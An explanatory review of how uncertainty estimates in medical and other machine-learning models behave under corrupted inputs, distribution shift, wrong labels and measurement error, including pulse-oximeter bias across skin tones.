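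The researchers trained a logistic regression, ordinary neural networks, a network with Monte Carlo dropout, three kinds of ensemble, and a network using Bayes-by-Backprop, which learns a bell curve for every weight instead of a single value. Their uncertainty scores included the highest class probability, predictive entropy and mutual information. For comparison, they trained two models that use only the inputs and do not predict death. One was an autoencoder, a network that compresses a record and then reconstructs it. A large reconstruction error suggests that the record is unusual. The other was probabilistic principal component analysis (PCA), which fits a bell-shaped distribution to the records and gives unusual ones a low probability.

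The measure of success was the AUC-ROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen unusual record gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Perfect detection gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Below 0.5, the model tends to be more certain about unusual records than about ordinary ones.

In the first test, the researchers picked one feature at random and multiplied it by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 in every test record. They repeated this for 100 features per model and averaged the results. The creatinine value entered in the wrong unit, off by a factor of 88.4, would lie near the lower end of this range. For most methods, the AUC-ROC fell to far below 0.5 as the factor grew, even though larger errors should be easier to detect. This happened with every uncertainty score the researchers used.

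Four models were exceptions to this trend. Two were the autoencoder and probabilistic PCA, which measure the input directly. The third was the anchored ensemble, which predicted deaths slightly less well than the ordinary ensemble, with an AUC-ROC of 0.837 against 0.847 on MIMIC-III. For mortality, the AUC-ROC is the chance that a patient who died had a higher predicted risk than one who survived. The fourth, Bayes-by-Backprop, reached only 0.628 on the same task. Ulmer and colleagues suspect that it detected the corrupted records because it had not fitted the data properly, so its success is not a reason to use it.

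A value 10,000 times too large is also the easiest error to catch by other means. In a second, harder test, the researchers removed one group of patients at a time from the training data and then tested the models on that group. The groups included newborns, elective and emergency admissions, women, men, Black and white patients, and people with particular diagnoses. In MIMIC-III, the models identified only the newborns as unlike the training data. The autoencoder and probabilistic PCA also performed poorly on the other groups, but not as badly as the models that predicted mortality.

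The number of features on which a group differed was a poor guide to whether a model could recognise it. In eICU, 81% of the features differed significantly between elective patients and the rest, yet a two-dimensional map of the records showed elective patients scattered among the others. With thousands of patients, even a small difference in averages is statistically significant, but a score for a single record cannot separate two groups that largely overlap.

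Most models trained on MIMIC-III without emergency admissions predicted deaths less well in that group, with an AUC-ROC of 0.71 to 0.74, against about 0.85 for patients in general. Their uncertainty scores were also barely better than guessing at identifying the group as new. Ulmer and colleagues warn that a hospital would discover the problem only after treating several such patients. Part of the drop is probably due to a lack of training data, because emergency admissions made up 87% of the stays and the models learned only from the rest.

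In the third test, patients looked unfamiliar but got good predictions, the reverse of the result for emergency patients. The researchers trained models on either MIMIC-III or eICU and tested them on the other. The two sets of records hardly overlapped on the map, but most uncertainty scores did not reliably tell them apart. The autoencoder and probabilistic PCA did best, while Bayes-by-Backprop and the anchored ensemble did fairly well only when trained on MIMIC-III. Mortality predictions were still good, with an AUC-ROC of 0.84 to 0.91 for every model except Bayes-by-Backprop. A method can therefore succeed at detecting unfamiliar inputs and fail at detecting wrong answers, or the reverse.

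### Degraded images and recordings

In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Pham, Cao and Huynh (2026) studied how to detect wrong answers in surgical video. Their neural network marks the pixels that belong to surgical instruments. They damaged each of 825 frames from three operations in six ways, at five levels of severity, and tested the network on the resulting 24,750 frames. They scored each answer by dividing the area shared by the predicted and true regions by the total area the two cover. A frame counted as a failure if this ratio fell below a threshold, set at either 0.5 or 0.75.

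The researchers compared the network's entropy, averaged over the pixels, with a monitor they built. The monitor is a set of boosted decision trees, which are small trees added one at a time, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Its 22 inputs describe the network's confidence, the shape of the region it marked, the change since the previous frame, and the quality of the image. To check that the monitor also worked on kinds of damage it was not trained on, they trained it on five kinds and tested it on the sixth. The table gives the chance that each score ranks a failed frame above a correct one.

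| Damage left out of the monitor's training | Entropy | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 0.839 | 0.912 |
| Motion blur | 0.497 | 0.779 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.455 | 0.806 |
| JPEG compression | 0.444 | 0.773 |
| Brightness | 0.331 | 0.801 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.319 | 0.811 |
| Average | 0.481 | 0.814 |

Entropy's performance varied widely with the type of damage, and its average of 0.481 was about what guessing would give. When the researchers altered the contrast, the network was usually less certain about the frames it got wrong than about those it got right, but the reverse was usually true when they altered the brightness or added noise.

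The monitor receives measures of image quality, so it might have been detecting damage instead of failure. Pham and colleagues also compared failures with correct answers among damaged frames only, and the monitor scored 0.946 while entropy scored 0.594. Confidence was still useful to the monitor, since the seven inputs describing it accounted for 58% of the trees' total feature importance, and a monitor using only those seven did only modestly worse on new kinds of damage. The network's output thus contained information about its errors that average entropy alone did not capture.

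The monitor is far from ready for an operating theatre. With a single alarm threshold, it flagged 40.4% of the correct frames at the middle level of severity. A threshold set to miss 10% of all failures missed half of those at the mildest level. Separate thresholds for each level fixed this but raised false alarms at the mildest level from 12.8% to 58.7%. The evidence is also limited, because there were only three operations and frames from the same operation resemble one another. Resampling whole operations gave a 95% interval of 0.48 to 0.99 for the monitor's AUC-ROC on undamaged frames at the lower failure threshold.

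They also report a result that goes against their title. They ran SAM2, a general-purpose model for marking objects in images and video, on surgical video without further training, but gave it a box around each instrument, taken from the true answers. It failed on 51.2% of frames at the stricter threshold. Entropy detected these failures almost perfectly, with an AUC-ROC of 0.984 and 0.988 at the two thresholds, while the monitor scored 0.896 and 0.930. The researchers compare SAM2's failure rate with the first network's 6.9% on undamaged frames, so the images appear to have been unfamiliar to SAM2 rather than damaged. SAM2 was appropriately uncertain about them, unlike the networks trained on intensive-care records.

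Results on ordinary photographs have been closer to those for the first surgical network. *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (2026) tested models on CIFAR-10 photographs with 19 kinds of damage at five levels of severity. As severity grew, a standard classifier's average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer) rose from 0.84 to 1.72, which the paper attributes to growing overconfidence. Loss also rises when a model makes more mistakes. However, a second model, which uses a Gaussian process inside the network, had confidence that matched its accuracy better than the standard classifier's did at every level of damage.

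Repeated runs of the same network do not reveal a mistake that they all make. *SECURE-AI* (2026), a study of cough detection from sound recordings, used 20 runs with Monte Carlo dropout. Predictive entropy was lower on average for wrong answers (0.451) than for right ones (0.571). Keeping only the half of the predictions with the lowest uncertainty lowered accuracy by 17.8 percentage points, when it should have raised it. The network was consistently wrong about certain sounds that were not coughs, so its outputs for them varied little between runs.

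### Wrong labels and noisy images

In the experiments so far, researchers changed the inputs or the population they came from. A record's outcome can also be wrong, for example when a hospital records a patient who died as having survived. *Different Corruptions, Different Signals* (Scott, Luo and Ho, 2026) compares the two kinds of error in federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. No one can inspect all the records, so some engineers use the model's uncertainty to find participants with bad data.

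Ten simulated participants trained a shared network on CIFAR-10 photographs or on SVHN house numbers, whose digits it had to read. The researchers corrupted 20%, 40% or 60% of the images held by two, four, six or eight participants. In each of these runs, they either gave the images random wrong labels or added random noise to the pixels. There were 450 runs. The researchers gave each image four scores: a variance that the network learned to predict, expected entropy and mutual information from dropout, and the loss on the recorded label. The table shows how often each score ranked a corrupted image above a clean one held by the same participant.

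| Images and corruption | Learned variance | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Loss on recorded label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wrong labels | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| SVHN, wrong labels | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10, noisy images | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| SVHN, noisy images | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

No measure of uncertainty detected the wrong labels, because the model calculates its uncertainty from the image, and the image of a cat is the same whether its label reads "cat" or "truck". The loss detects the error because it compares the prediction with the label, so it is useful for cleaning past records but not for a new patient, whose outcome no one knows yet. The loss also became less reliable as wrong labels became more common. With eight participants and 60% wrong labels, its AUC-ROC fell to 0.70 on CIFAR-10 and 0.86 on SVHN, probably because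 the network had begun to learn the wrong labels.

The errors that the uncertainty estimates did not reflect were also the ones that reduced accuracy. In the worst case, wrong labels cut accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 69.7% to 31.1%. Noisy images raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points, much as noise that engineers add on purpose can make a model more robust.

The network had therefore learned from noisy images, which could explain its confidence about them. The detailed results are consistent with this explanation. With eight noisy participants, the AUC-ROC of expected entropy on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.70 when a fifth of their images were noisy to 0.60 when three fifths were. The inverted result for learned variance on SVHN, 0.28, has no such explanation, and Scott and colleagues call its cause unresolved.

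The experiments also show that ranking whole participants by average uncertainty, instead of comparing images held by the same participant, can mislead. In runs without any corruption, such rankings still separated the participants later chosen for corruption from the rest, with an AUC-ROC from 0.36 to 0.67, because participants held different mixes of images. Any test of uncertainty on "bad" data from a different source has the same weakness, since the source may differ in other ways too.

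The labels in this experiment were wrong at random. If everyone had labelled cats as dogs, the network might have learned to be unsure about cats or to call them dogs. The experiment also used only one level of noise and one type of network.

### Tabular foundation models

For tables of patient data, the most important development since 2020 is the tabular foundation model. TabPFN and TabICL are the best-known families. Developers train such a network once, mostly on millions of artificial tables. A hospital then gives it the records and outcomes of past patients, along with the records of new patients, and the network returns predictions in a single pass without further training. In principle, its output approximates the average over plausible models that a full Bayesian calculation would give.

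These models predict very well, but their confidence is less dependable. *High Performance, Low Reliability* (De Melo Costa, Popineau and colleagues, 2026) compared four of them with boosted trees and other methods on 112 datasets, using conformal prediction with a target coverage of 90%. The researchers grouped the cases by the number of answers in the prediction set, measured coverage in each group, and took the lowest figure. A model does badly on this measure if it often gives a single confident answer that is wrong, even if its larger sets bring average coverage up to 90%.

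The foundation models had the best AUC-ROC, 0.87 to 0.89 against 0.86 for boosted trees, but their lowest coverage was 49% to 52%, against 53% to 54%. That gap is small compared with the variation between datasets, and a group with few cases can have low coverage by chance. On 20 very noisy artificial datasets with poorly separated classes, the gap was much wider, at 61% against 84%. The new cases in these tests came from the same distribution as the old ones, and De Melo Costa and colleagues leave distribution shift to future work.

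*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine foundation models under distribution shift, but measured only the quality of their predictions. The study gave each model data from one population and tested it on another. For example, a model might predict voter turnout in the American South from records of other regions, or high blood lead in children whose households were at a different level of poverty from those in its data. Across the three shifts studied, the average drop in AUC-ROC ranged from 0.003 for voting to 0.060 for blood lead.

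They conclude that the type of shift matters more than whether a model's pretraining tables were real or artificial. The effect of the type of shift is well supported. The comparison of pretraining data is weaker, because they count the TabPFN models as pretrained on real data, while other authors describe TabPFN's pretraining data as artificial.

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, argue that foundation models can fail silently, making more errors without becoming more uncertain, because of how developers train them. In each artificial training table, the past and new cases come from the same process, so the network never has to deal with new cases from elsewhere. A version of TabPFN pretrained on processes that change over time didn't solve the problem. Shifts still did harm on every dataset where they had done harm before, and the harm grew on three of them.

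Their alternative is an alarm for whole batches of new cases. They briefly retrain the last part of the network to change its predictions on the new batch while staying correct on a set of past cases with known outcomes. These aims conflict when the batch resembles the past data, so the loss on the past cases stays high. When the batch differs, the network can meet both aims and the loss falls further, so an unusually low loss sets off the alarm. On 14 datasets, this method matched or beat 15 other signals, including entropy and the highest class probability, at detecting harmful shifts, and it raised fewer false alarms on harmless ones.

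However, in explaining why this works, Nguyen and colleagues assume that the network is initially unsure about the shifted cases. A batch of confident errors, like the noisy surgical frames, could violate that assumption. Their proof covers only extreme shifts, and its condition did not hold on any of the ten datasets they checked, but direct measurements supported the proposed mechanism on nine of them.

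Two other studies give reasons to be less pessimistic. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues, 2026) compared TabPFN's numerical forecasts with those of Gaussian processes. On a buckling problem from mechanics with only 40 training cases and little noise, the Gaussian process's 95% intervals had an average width of just 0.04 standard deviations of the outcome, and it was penalized heavily for outcomes that fell outside them. TabPFN's intervals were about 15 times as wide and contained almost every outcome. Its point forecasts were worse, but its intervals were suitably wide. On other problems, where the kernel suited the function, the Gaussian process gave much better intervals.

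*GOTabPFN* (Habib, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest counterexample to silent failure, because its model became less confident when given unusual inputs, which most of the mortality models in 2020 failed to do. The method compresses very large numbers of features into a few before passing them to TabPFN. On a colon dataset with 62 samples, the average probability of the favoured answer was 0.967 for the original records, 0.810 for Gaussian noise, 0.795 for records with permuted columns and 0.883 for blank records with constant values. Entropy rose from 0.106 for the original records to 0.424, 0.446 and 0.360 respectively.

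It is still too weak in at least one of these cases. A blank record contains no information about the patient, so a model can do no better than predict the more common class, which accounts for 40 of the 62 samples. The justified confidence is therefore 64.5%, which is also the accuracy Habib and colleagues measured in a separate test of all-zero inputs. But the average confidence for blank records was 88%. The starting figure may also be too high. Accuracy on the original records was 98.4% in this test but 88.2% in repeated cross-validation, where the same method had to classify samples it had not seen. The difference suggests that the model in this test had already seen many of the samples with their labels.

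### What separates the cases

The evidence is strongest that the type of corruption matters, because two of the studies varied it while keeping the network and its task the same. In the surgical study, entropy was useful for changes in contrast but misleading for noise. In the federated study, it changed when images were noisy but not when labels were wrong.

The hospital's creatinine model suggests why the type matters. A healthy patient whose creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL is wrongly recorded as 3.3 gets a predicted risk of 49% and almost the maximum entropy, whereas the entry of 88.4 left almost no entropy. A larger error can leave less entropy because entropy depends on how far the recorded value lies from the point where the model is evenly split. Multiplying a feature by 10,000 usually pushes a record away from that point, while scrambling many features at once tends to mix evidence for both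 answers and may move the record towards it. This would account for both the intensive-care and colon results, although no one has tested the explanation on the same model.

Uncertainty on unusual inputs also depends on the type of model. On the same corrupted intensive-care records, an anchored ensemble gave some warning, while an ordinary ensemble gave none. *Effect of Photoplethysmogram Artifacts on Uncertainty in Atrial Fibrillation Detection* (2026) compares two models that detect an irregular heartbeat from optical pulse-sensor signals. One uses features designed by engineers, and the other learns its own. The first had lower entropy on disturbed signals than the second had on clean ones, except when the sensor had poor contact with the skin. An entropy threshold chosen for the second model would therefore miss most disturbances if applied to the first. Entropy values are comparable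 only within one model, so an engineer who replaces the model has to choose the threshold again.

The evidence is weakest on whether exposure to the corruption during pretraining helps. Johnson and colleagues note that the developers of later TabPFN versions added missing values, uninformative features and outliers to the artificial pretraining tables, and that the model's uncertainty depends closely on those tables. TabPFN's lower confidence on the damaged colon records fits this account. But the network in the federated study also learned from noisy images, and the noise became harder to detect as it became more common. Both outcomes could be reasonable, because a model that has learned to predict accurately despite noise should stay confident, while one that has learned that outliers are uninformative should become less confident. Settling this would require pretraining the same network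 with and without the corruption and comparing both confidence and accuracy.

### Deliberately manipulated inputs

People sometimes alter inputs to get a particular answer from a model. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) tested such manipulation on credit records, assuming an attacker with full access to the model. Accuracy on manipulated records of the class under attack fell to 8.5% for TabPFN and 10.2% for TabICL, while the most robust specialised model kept 52.6%. A defence that changes only the examples given to the foundation model raised its accuracy from 9.9% to 41.2%. The study measured accuracy, not uncertainty, so it doesn't show whether the models became less confident about the manipulated records.

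## Measurement error in the features

Features can also be wrong unintentionally, because every instrument has some error. Predictive uncertainty includes the error typical of the training data, but it does not reflect an error that has since grown or that is worse for some groups of patients. Someone then has to estimate the error separately and work out how much it could change the prediction.

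### Classical and Berkson error

Statisticians distinguish two kinds of random error. In classical error, recorded values scatter around the true one, as repeated readings from a blood analyser do. In Berkson error, true values scatter around the recorded one. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* gives the typical case, in which researchers assign everyone in a group the same value and the individuals' true values vary around it. For example, they might assign everyone on an island contaminated by a nuclear accident the island's average radiation dose. Recorded values vary more than true ones under classical error and, as *Shared and unshared exposure measurement error in occupational cohort studies* explains, less under Berkson error.

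Classical error flattens a fitted slope. Suppose an outcome rises by 2 units for every unit of a feature. The true feature has a mean of 0 and a variance of 4, the sensor adds noise with a variance of 1, and other causes add noise with a variance of 1 to the outcome. The recorded values then have a variance of 5. A high reading is usually high partly because the noise happened to push it up, so a reading of 5 comes, on average, from a true value of only 4 (if everything follows a bell curve). The outcome at that reading averages 8 instead of 10, and a line fitted to the readings has a slope of 8/5, or 1.6. In general:

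fitted slope = true slope × (variance of true values / variance of recorded values)

*Measurement error in time-series analysis* calls the fraction the reliability ratio. Here it is 0.8.

Now suppose the recorded values are exact group averages with a variance of 3, and individuals vary around their group's average with a variance of 1. People recorded at 5 have true values that average 5, so their outcomes average 10 and the fitted slope equals the true slope of 2. The differences between individuals still make the forecasts less accurate by raising the error variance from 1 to 1 + 2² × 1 = 5. *Shared Dosimetry Error in Epidemiological Dose-Response Analyses* states the result for linear models. In a logistic model like the hospital's, Berkson error also flattens the curve slightly, because averaging the risk over a range of true values pulls it towards 50%.

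### Noise that the training data already contain

For prediction, the flatter line is the right one. Among cases with the same reading, the true feature has a variance of 0.8, so the forecasts have an error variance of:

1 + 2² × 0.8 = 4.2

An ordinary regression estimates this error variance of 4.2 from its own errors on the training data. Its 95% interval, 4.0 units either way, therefore includes the sensor noise and covers 95% of new cases, even though the model doesn't describe the sensor. Using the true slope of 2 would make the forecasts worse, because it would also double the noise in each reading and raise the error variance to 5. A researcher should correct the slope to learn how the outcome depends on the true feature, but not to forecast from similar readings.

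Suppose the sensor ages and its noise variance rises to 4. The error of a forecast is now the part of the true feature that the flat slope leaves out, plus the noise multiplied by 1.6, plus the noise in the outcome:

(2 − 1.6)² × 4 + 1.6² × 4 + 1 = 11.88

The interval is still 4.0 units either way but now covers only about 76% of cases. The table also shows what happens if the hospital replaces the sensor with a perfect one.

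| Sensor noise variance in use | Error variance of the existing model | Coverage of its 95% interval | Error variance after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.64 | 99.8% | 1 |
| 1 (as in training) | 4.2 | 95% | 4.2 |
| 4 | 11.88 | 76% | 9 |

The model gives the same forecast and interval for a reading of 3 whichever sensor produced it. An engineer could notice over many readings that the variance had risen from 5 to 8, but no single reading would look odd.

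If the engineer knows the new noise level, they can easily correct the interval by using an error variance of 4.2 + 1.6² × 3 = 11.88, where 3 is the extra noise variance. Adding the full new variance of 4 would count the old noise twice, since the 4.2 already includes it. Refitting the model to readings from the aged sensor is better, because it lowers the slope from 1.6 to 1.0 and the error variance from 11.88 to 9.

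Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, found the same pattern in logistic models. They simulated 432 combinations of measurement error in training and in use, with 2,000 cases in each dataset, and repeated each combination 10,000 times. When the error was the same in both, the predicted risks were right on average, however large the error was. When a model with one feature was given noisier measurements than it was trained on, its AUC-ROC fell from 0.745 to 0.655, and its calibration slope was 0.38. The calibration slope is how much the real log-odds change for each unit of predicted log-odds, so it should be 1. At 0.38, patients with a predicted risk of 88% have a real risk of about 68%.

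More precise measurements also worsen calibration. They raised the AUC-ROC from 0.655 to 0.745, but the calibration slope was 3.1, which means the predicted risks were much too close to the average. A hospital that buys a better instrument and checks only the AUC-ROC would miss the miscalibration.

Luijken and colleagues also simulated systematic error, in which every reading is off by a constant amount or a constant factor. A constant upward shift left the AUC-ROC unchanged because it affected all patients equally, but it made the model overestimate their risk. In their third category, differential error, the error depends on the outcome. This can happen when doctors start using a model, because they might weigh the patients they worry about on a scale but record the weight the other patients report.

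A hospital can estimate such effects before it deploys a model. Luijken, Song and Groenwold (2022), in *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity*, propose choosing one feature that staff will measure differently in practice, searching the literature for the likely size of the difference, and simulating its effect on the model. Their example is a model that predicts the six-year risk of type 2 diabetes. They assumed that body mass index came from scales and measuring tapes when the model was tested, but would come from self-reported height and weight in the clinics that used it. The analysis requires someone to anticipate the change, so it would not help with a sensor that ages unnoticed.

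### Passing a known error through the model

When the size of a measurement error is known, one can calculate how far it could move a single prediction. Suppose a patient has a creatinine reading of 3.0, the possible true values follow a bell curve centred on 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the hospital's formula for the risk of death holds for true creatinine. If the hospital had instead fitted the formula to equally noisy readings, the calculation would count the noise twice. For a true creatinine of exactly 3.0, the formula gives a 42.6% risk of death.

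The delta method treats the model as a straight line near the reading:

variance of the output ≈ (slope at the reading)² × variance of the input

The risk rises by 22 percentage points per mg/dL at a creatinine of 3.0, so the standard deviation of the risk is about 0.22 × 0.5, or 11 points. With several features, the variance is approximately JΣJᵀ, where J contains the slope for each feature and Σ the variances and covariances of their errors. *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models* (2026) applies the same approximation to the parameters, which divides the output's variance into a part from the input, a part from the parameters, and terms for any correlation between the two. For this patient, the input contributes 0.9² × 0.5² = 0.20 to the variance of the log-odds. If the coefficient has a standard deviation of 0.14, as in the earlier example, it contributes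 3² × 0.14² = 0.18, so the error in the blood test and the limited records add about equally to the variance.

The delta method takes little extra computation, but it fails where the model is strongly nonlinear within the range of the error. In a decision tree with a threshold at 3.2 mg/dL, the slope at 3.0 is zero, so the estimated uncertainty is zero too, but about a third of the possible true values lie above the threshold and would get a different risk. The method can work better on smoother models. Diamzon and Venturi (2025), in *Uncertainty propagation in feed-forward neural network models*, studied networks with leaky ReLU units, which output a small fraction of a negative sum instead of zero. A linear approximation agreed closely with simulation even when the input errors were large, though they tested it on only one network, which was used in place of a mathematical operator.

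Monte Carlo sampling avoids the straight-line assumption. The hospital draws many creatinine values from the bell curve and computes the risk for each. The risks average 42.9%, with a standard deviation of 10.5 points, and 95% of them lie between 23% and 64%. This method works for any model, including a decision tree, and for error distributions of any shape, but it requires a lot of computation. With 100 draws and an ensemble of five networks, a single patient requires 500 predictions, and the average risk would still be uncertain by about a percentage point. Valdenegro-Toro, de Jong and Zullich (2024), in *Unified Uncertainties*, consider the method infeasible for large models and datasets.

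A third method passes a mean and a variance through a neural network one layer at a time. For a weighted sum, *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) multiplies each input's variance by the square of its weight and adds the results. At each nonlinear step, it uses the delta method. The rule for sums assumes that the inputs are independent. If two units both carry the creatinine value and the next unit subtracts one from the other, their errors cancel, but the rule adds their variances.

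*Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (2026) instead uses exact formulas for the mean and covariance of each layer's output. For example, if the sum entering a ReLU unit follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the output has a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. The delta method cannot handle this case because the ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at the mean.

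However, the output is no longer a bell curve, since it is zero half the time and never negative. The method still treats it as one when computing the next layer, even though a bell curve with that mean and variance would be negative a quarter of the time. Such approximations are hard to avoid because, as *Flowing with Confidence* (2026) notes, stacking nonlinear layers generally breaks the exact formula. *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (2026) derives exact results for special cases.

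All three methods need the right description of the error. If several laboratory values come from one diluted blood sample, they are all too low, and a calculation that assumes independent errors would miss this shared error. Allowing only for the analyser's usual error would not help with the creatinine value entered in the wrong unit, because every value near 88.4 gives almost the same risk. The hospital would have to include the possibility of a wrong unit in its description of the error.

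### Why entropy hides the range

Because of the measurement error, the patient's risk could be anywhere from 23% to 64%, but the average risk rises only from 42.6% to 42.9% because the effects of high and low true values nearly cancel. Predictive entropy depends only on the average risk, so it rises only from 0.682 to 0.683 nats. This patient therefore has the same predictive entropy as one whose risk is known to be 42.9%.

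Splitting the entropy helps only a little. We can treat each possible creatinine value as a member of an ensemble and apply the formula for mutual information. The expected entropy is 0.660 nats, and the mutual information is 0.023 nats, which is how much an exact second measurement would reduce the entropy on average. This reduction is negligible for predicting death, because even with a perfect blood test, no one could say with much confidence whether this patient will die.

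But a second test could change the treatment. Suppose doctors start a treatment when the risk exceeds 50%, which happens above a creatinine of 3.33. There is a 25% chance that the patient's true value is above that. A doctor deciding whether to repeat the test would learn more from the 25% chance, or from the range of 23% to 64%, than from either entropy figure.

### Networks that receive the noise level

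Another approach is to give the network the noise level of each input and let it learn how to adjust its predictions. In the earlier linear example, it would have to learn that the best slope is 1.6 for a sensor with a noise variance of 1 and 1.0 for one with a noise variance of 4.

Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich tested whether networks adjust their confidence in this way. They built networks with two inputs, one for the features and one for the noise level, and compared a plain network with five methods of estimating uncertainty. They used a toy problem of two interlocking crescents and 70,000 small pictures of clothing. They trained the crescent networks at a noise level of 0.2 and tested them at levels up to 2.0. Only ensembles and Flipout, a variant of Bayes-by-Backprop, became much less confident as the noise level rose. Dropout and the other methods barely responded. The results on clothing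 were similar, though they did not test one of the methods there.

Most of the networks trained on several noise levels learned to ignore the second input, although the variety should have made it easier to learn to use it. With five levels, confidence hardly varied for most methods. The exception is Flipout according to the paper's text, but ensembles according to a figure caption.

The design of the experiment may explain this. As described, the first input always contained the original, clean data, and the second contained random numbers whose spread was the noise level. The features were therefore always correct, and a network could ignore the second input without doing worse. The drop in confidence of the ensembles and Flipout may also be a reaction to unfamiliar input rather than a learned response to noise. The networks were trained at only one noise level, so a higher one was unfamiliar,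 and the members of an ensemble can disagree about any unfamiliar input. A fairer test would corrupt the features by the amount stated in the second input.

In *Unified Uncertainties*, from a year earlier, Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues instead passed the noise through an existing network. They combined the delta method or Monte Carlo sampling with methods such as ensembles and dropout to estimate aleatoric, epistemic and input uncertainty separately. On the crescents, the estimated input uncertainty rose with the noise under Monte Carlo sampling but hardly changed under the delta method, where epistemic uncertainty rose instead.

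They prefer the delta method because its boundary between the classes stayed clear when the noise was large. But the method evaluates the network at the recorded value however noisy it is, so the boundary could not have moved. Judging by their formulas, the input part stayed flat because they define it as the variance of the average outputs, which the noise does not affect under the delta method. The variance that the method does calculate goes into the part they label epistemic. They tested the approach only on toy data with bell-shaped noise, and its main value now is as an early attempt to give input uncertainty its own category.

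*DnNP*, the 2026 paper on noisy sensor readings, presents the most developed method of this kind, the denoising neural process. A neural process is a network trained on many related forecasting problems so that it can solve a new one from a few examples. The denoising version adds a component that turns a noisy reading into a distribution over the true value. The network forecasts from values drawn from that distribution, and training adjusts both parts together.

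The paper proves that a model which treats readings as exact and allows only for ordinary noise in the outcome has an error that no choice of forecast can remove. In the linear example, such a model would use a variance of 1 where the real one is 4.2, which adds at least 0.88 nats of loss per case. When measurement errors are small, the added loss scales with the fourth power of their standard deviation, so halving the sensor's error reduces it sixteenfold. The theorem does not apply to a model that estimates its variance from its own errors, as ordinary regression does. That model would estimate a variance of 4.2, which would be correct until the sensor changed.

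The researchers tested the denoising version on data from 34 air-quality sensors in Brookline, Massachusetts, where the task was to estimate fine-particle pollution at places without a sensor. They took the noise in temperature and humidity from the manufacturer's specifications. With location and humidity as features, denoising reduced the typical error from 0.457 to 0.320 on a logarithmic scale, and the average loss from 1.098 to 0.296. On air-pressure data from 29 Californian weather stations, it reduced the typical error for all three sets of features, but the average loss was tied for one of them.

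The assumed noise level can be approximate. In a simulation with a true noise level of 0.3, the typical error stayed between 0.363 and 0.406 when the assumed level ranged from half to twice the true value. The network can also estimate the noise level, with slightly worse results.

Some of the improvement probably has other causes. In a test with handwritten digits, the researchers added noise to the pixel positions. The lowest noise level shifted pixels by only 0.02 pixels on average, yet the share of recognisable digits from the ordinary neural process fell from 71% without noise to 21%. So small a shift can hardly explain this drop, and the ordinary version may have been at a disadvantage for another reason. The air-quality sensors were also fairly precise, with a stated temperature accuracy of 0.2 °C, and random variation during training can by itself make a network more robust.

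The method assumes that errors average to zero and are independent across readings. An instrument that reads too high for some people violates the first assumption.

### Pulse oximeters and skin tone

A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen saturation from how much red and infrared light passes through a finger. Skin pigment can affect this measurement. A sample of arterial blood gives a more accurate value, but taking one is invasive, so doctors mostly rely on the oximeter. The dangerous error is hidden hypoxemia, in which the blood has too little oxygen but the oximeter shows an acceptable value.

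*Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements* describes an earlier study by Sjoding and colleagues. In both groups they examined, a true saturation below 88% with an oximeter reading between 92% and 96% was almost three times as common among Black patients as among white patients. The newer analysis, of 87,971 patients in five databases, also found that accuracy differed between racial and ethnic groups, and linked hidden hypoxemia to higher mortality.

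The error differs between racial groups in its spread as well as its average. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* includes a study of 151,070 patients in which the oximeter read 0.2 points too low on average for white patients and 0.6 points too high for Black patients, with standard deviations of 6.3 and 9.1 points. Since the averages differ by less than one point, the larger spread probably explains many of the dangerous readings. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* reports the same combination in American veterans' hospitals. For Black patients there, an accurate reading earlier in the stay was also weaker evidence that later readings would be accurate. Most of the methods above assume a single noise level for all patients, which would be wrong for both groups.

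In *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children*, the oximeter also overestimated saturation more for Black children than for white children, by an average of 4.3 points compared with 3.5. A low saturation was hidden in 9.6% of the readings for Black children and 5.8% of those for white children. A systematic review, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, concludes that hidden hypoxemia is likely more common among Black patients, but that the evidence is insufficient to say how far it causes racial differences in health.

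The error can also enter features that doctors derive from the readings. Sleep clinics use oximeters to judge how severe a patient's sleep apnea is. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports on a study from Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group. In Black participants, scoring based on oxygen levels identified about 20% fewer of the breathing interruptions visible in the airflow than it did in white participants. A model that receives the severity score would inherit the undercount.

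Martins, Matos and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Impact of Pulse Oximetry Bias in Machine Learning*, measured the effect on risk models directly. They collected 163,396 pairs of oximeter readings and arterial blood values, taken within five minutes of each other, from 34,252 American intensive-care patients. They trained two versions of each model, identical except that one used the oximeter reading and the other the blood value. The models predicted death in hospital and two measures of organ failure. The main results come from boosted trees.

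For patients whose oximeter read at least 3 points too high, the version of the model that used the blood value identified 63% of the deaths, and the version that used the oximeter reading identified 59%. The oximeter made these patients look healthier than they were, so the version that relied on it missed more deaths.

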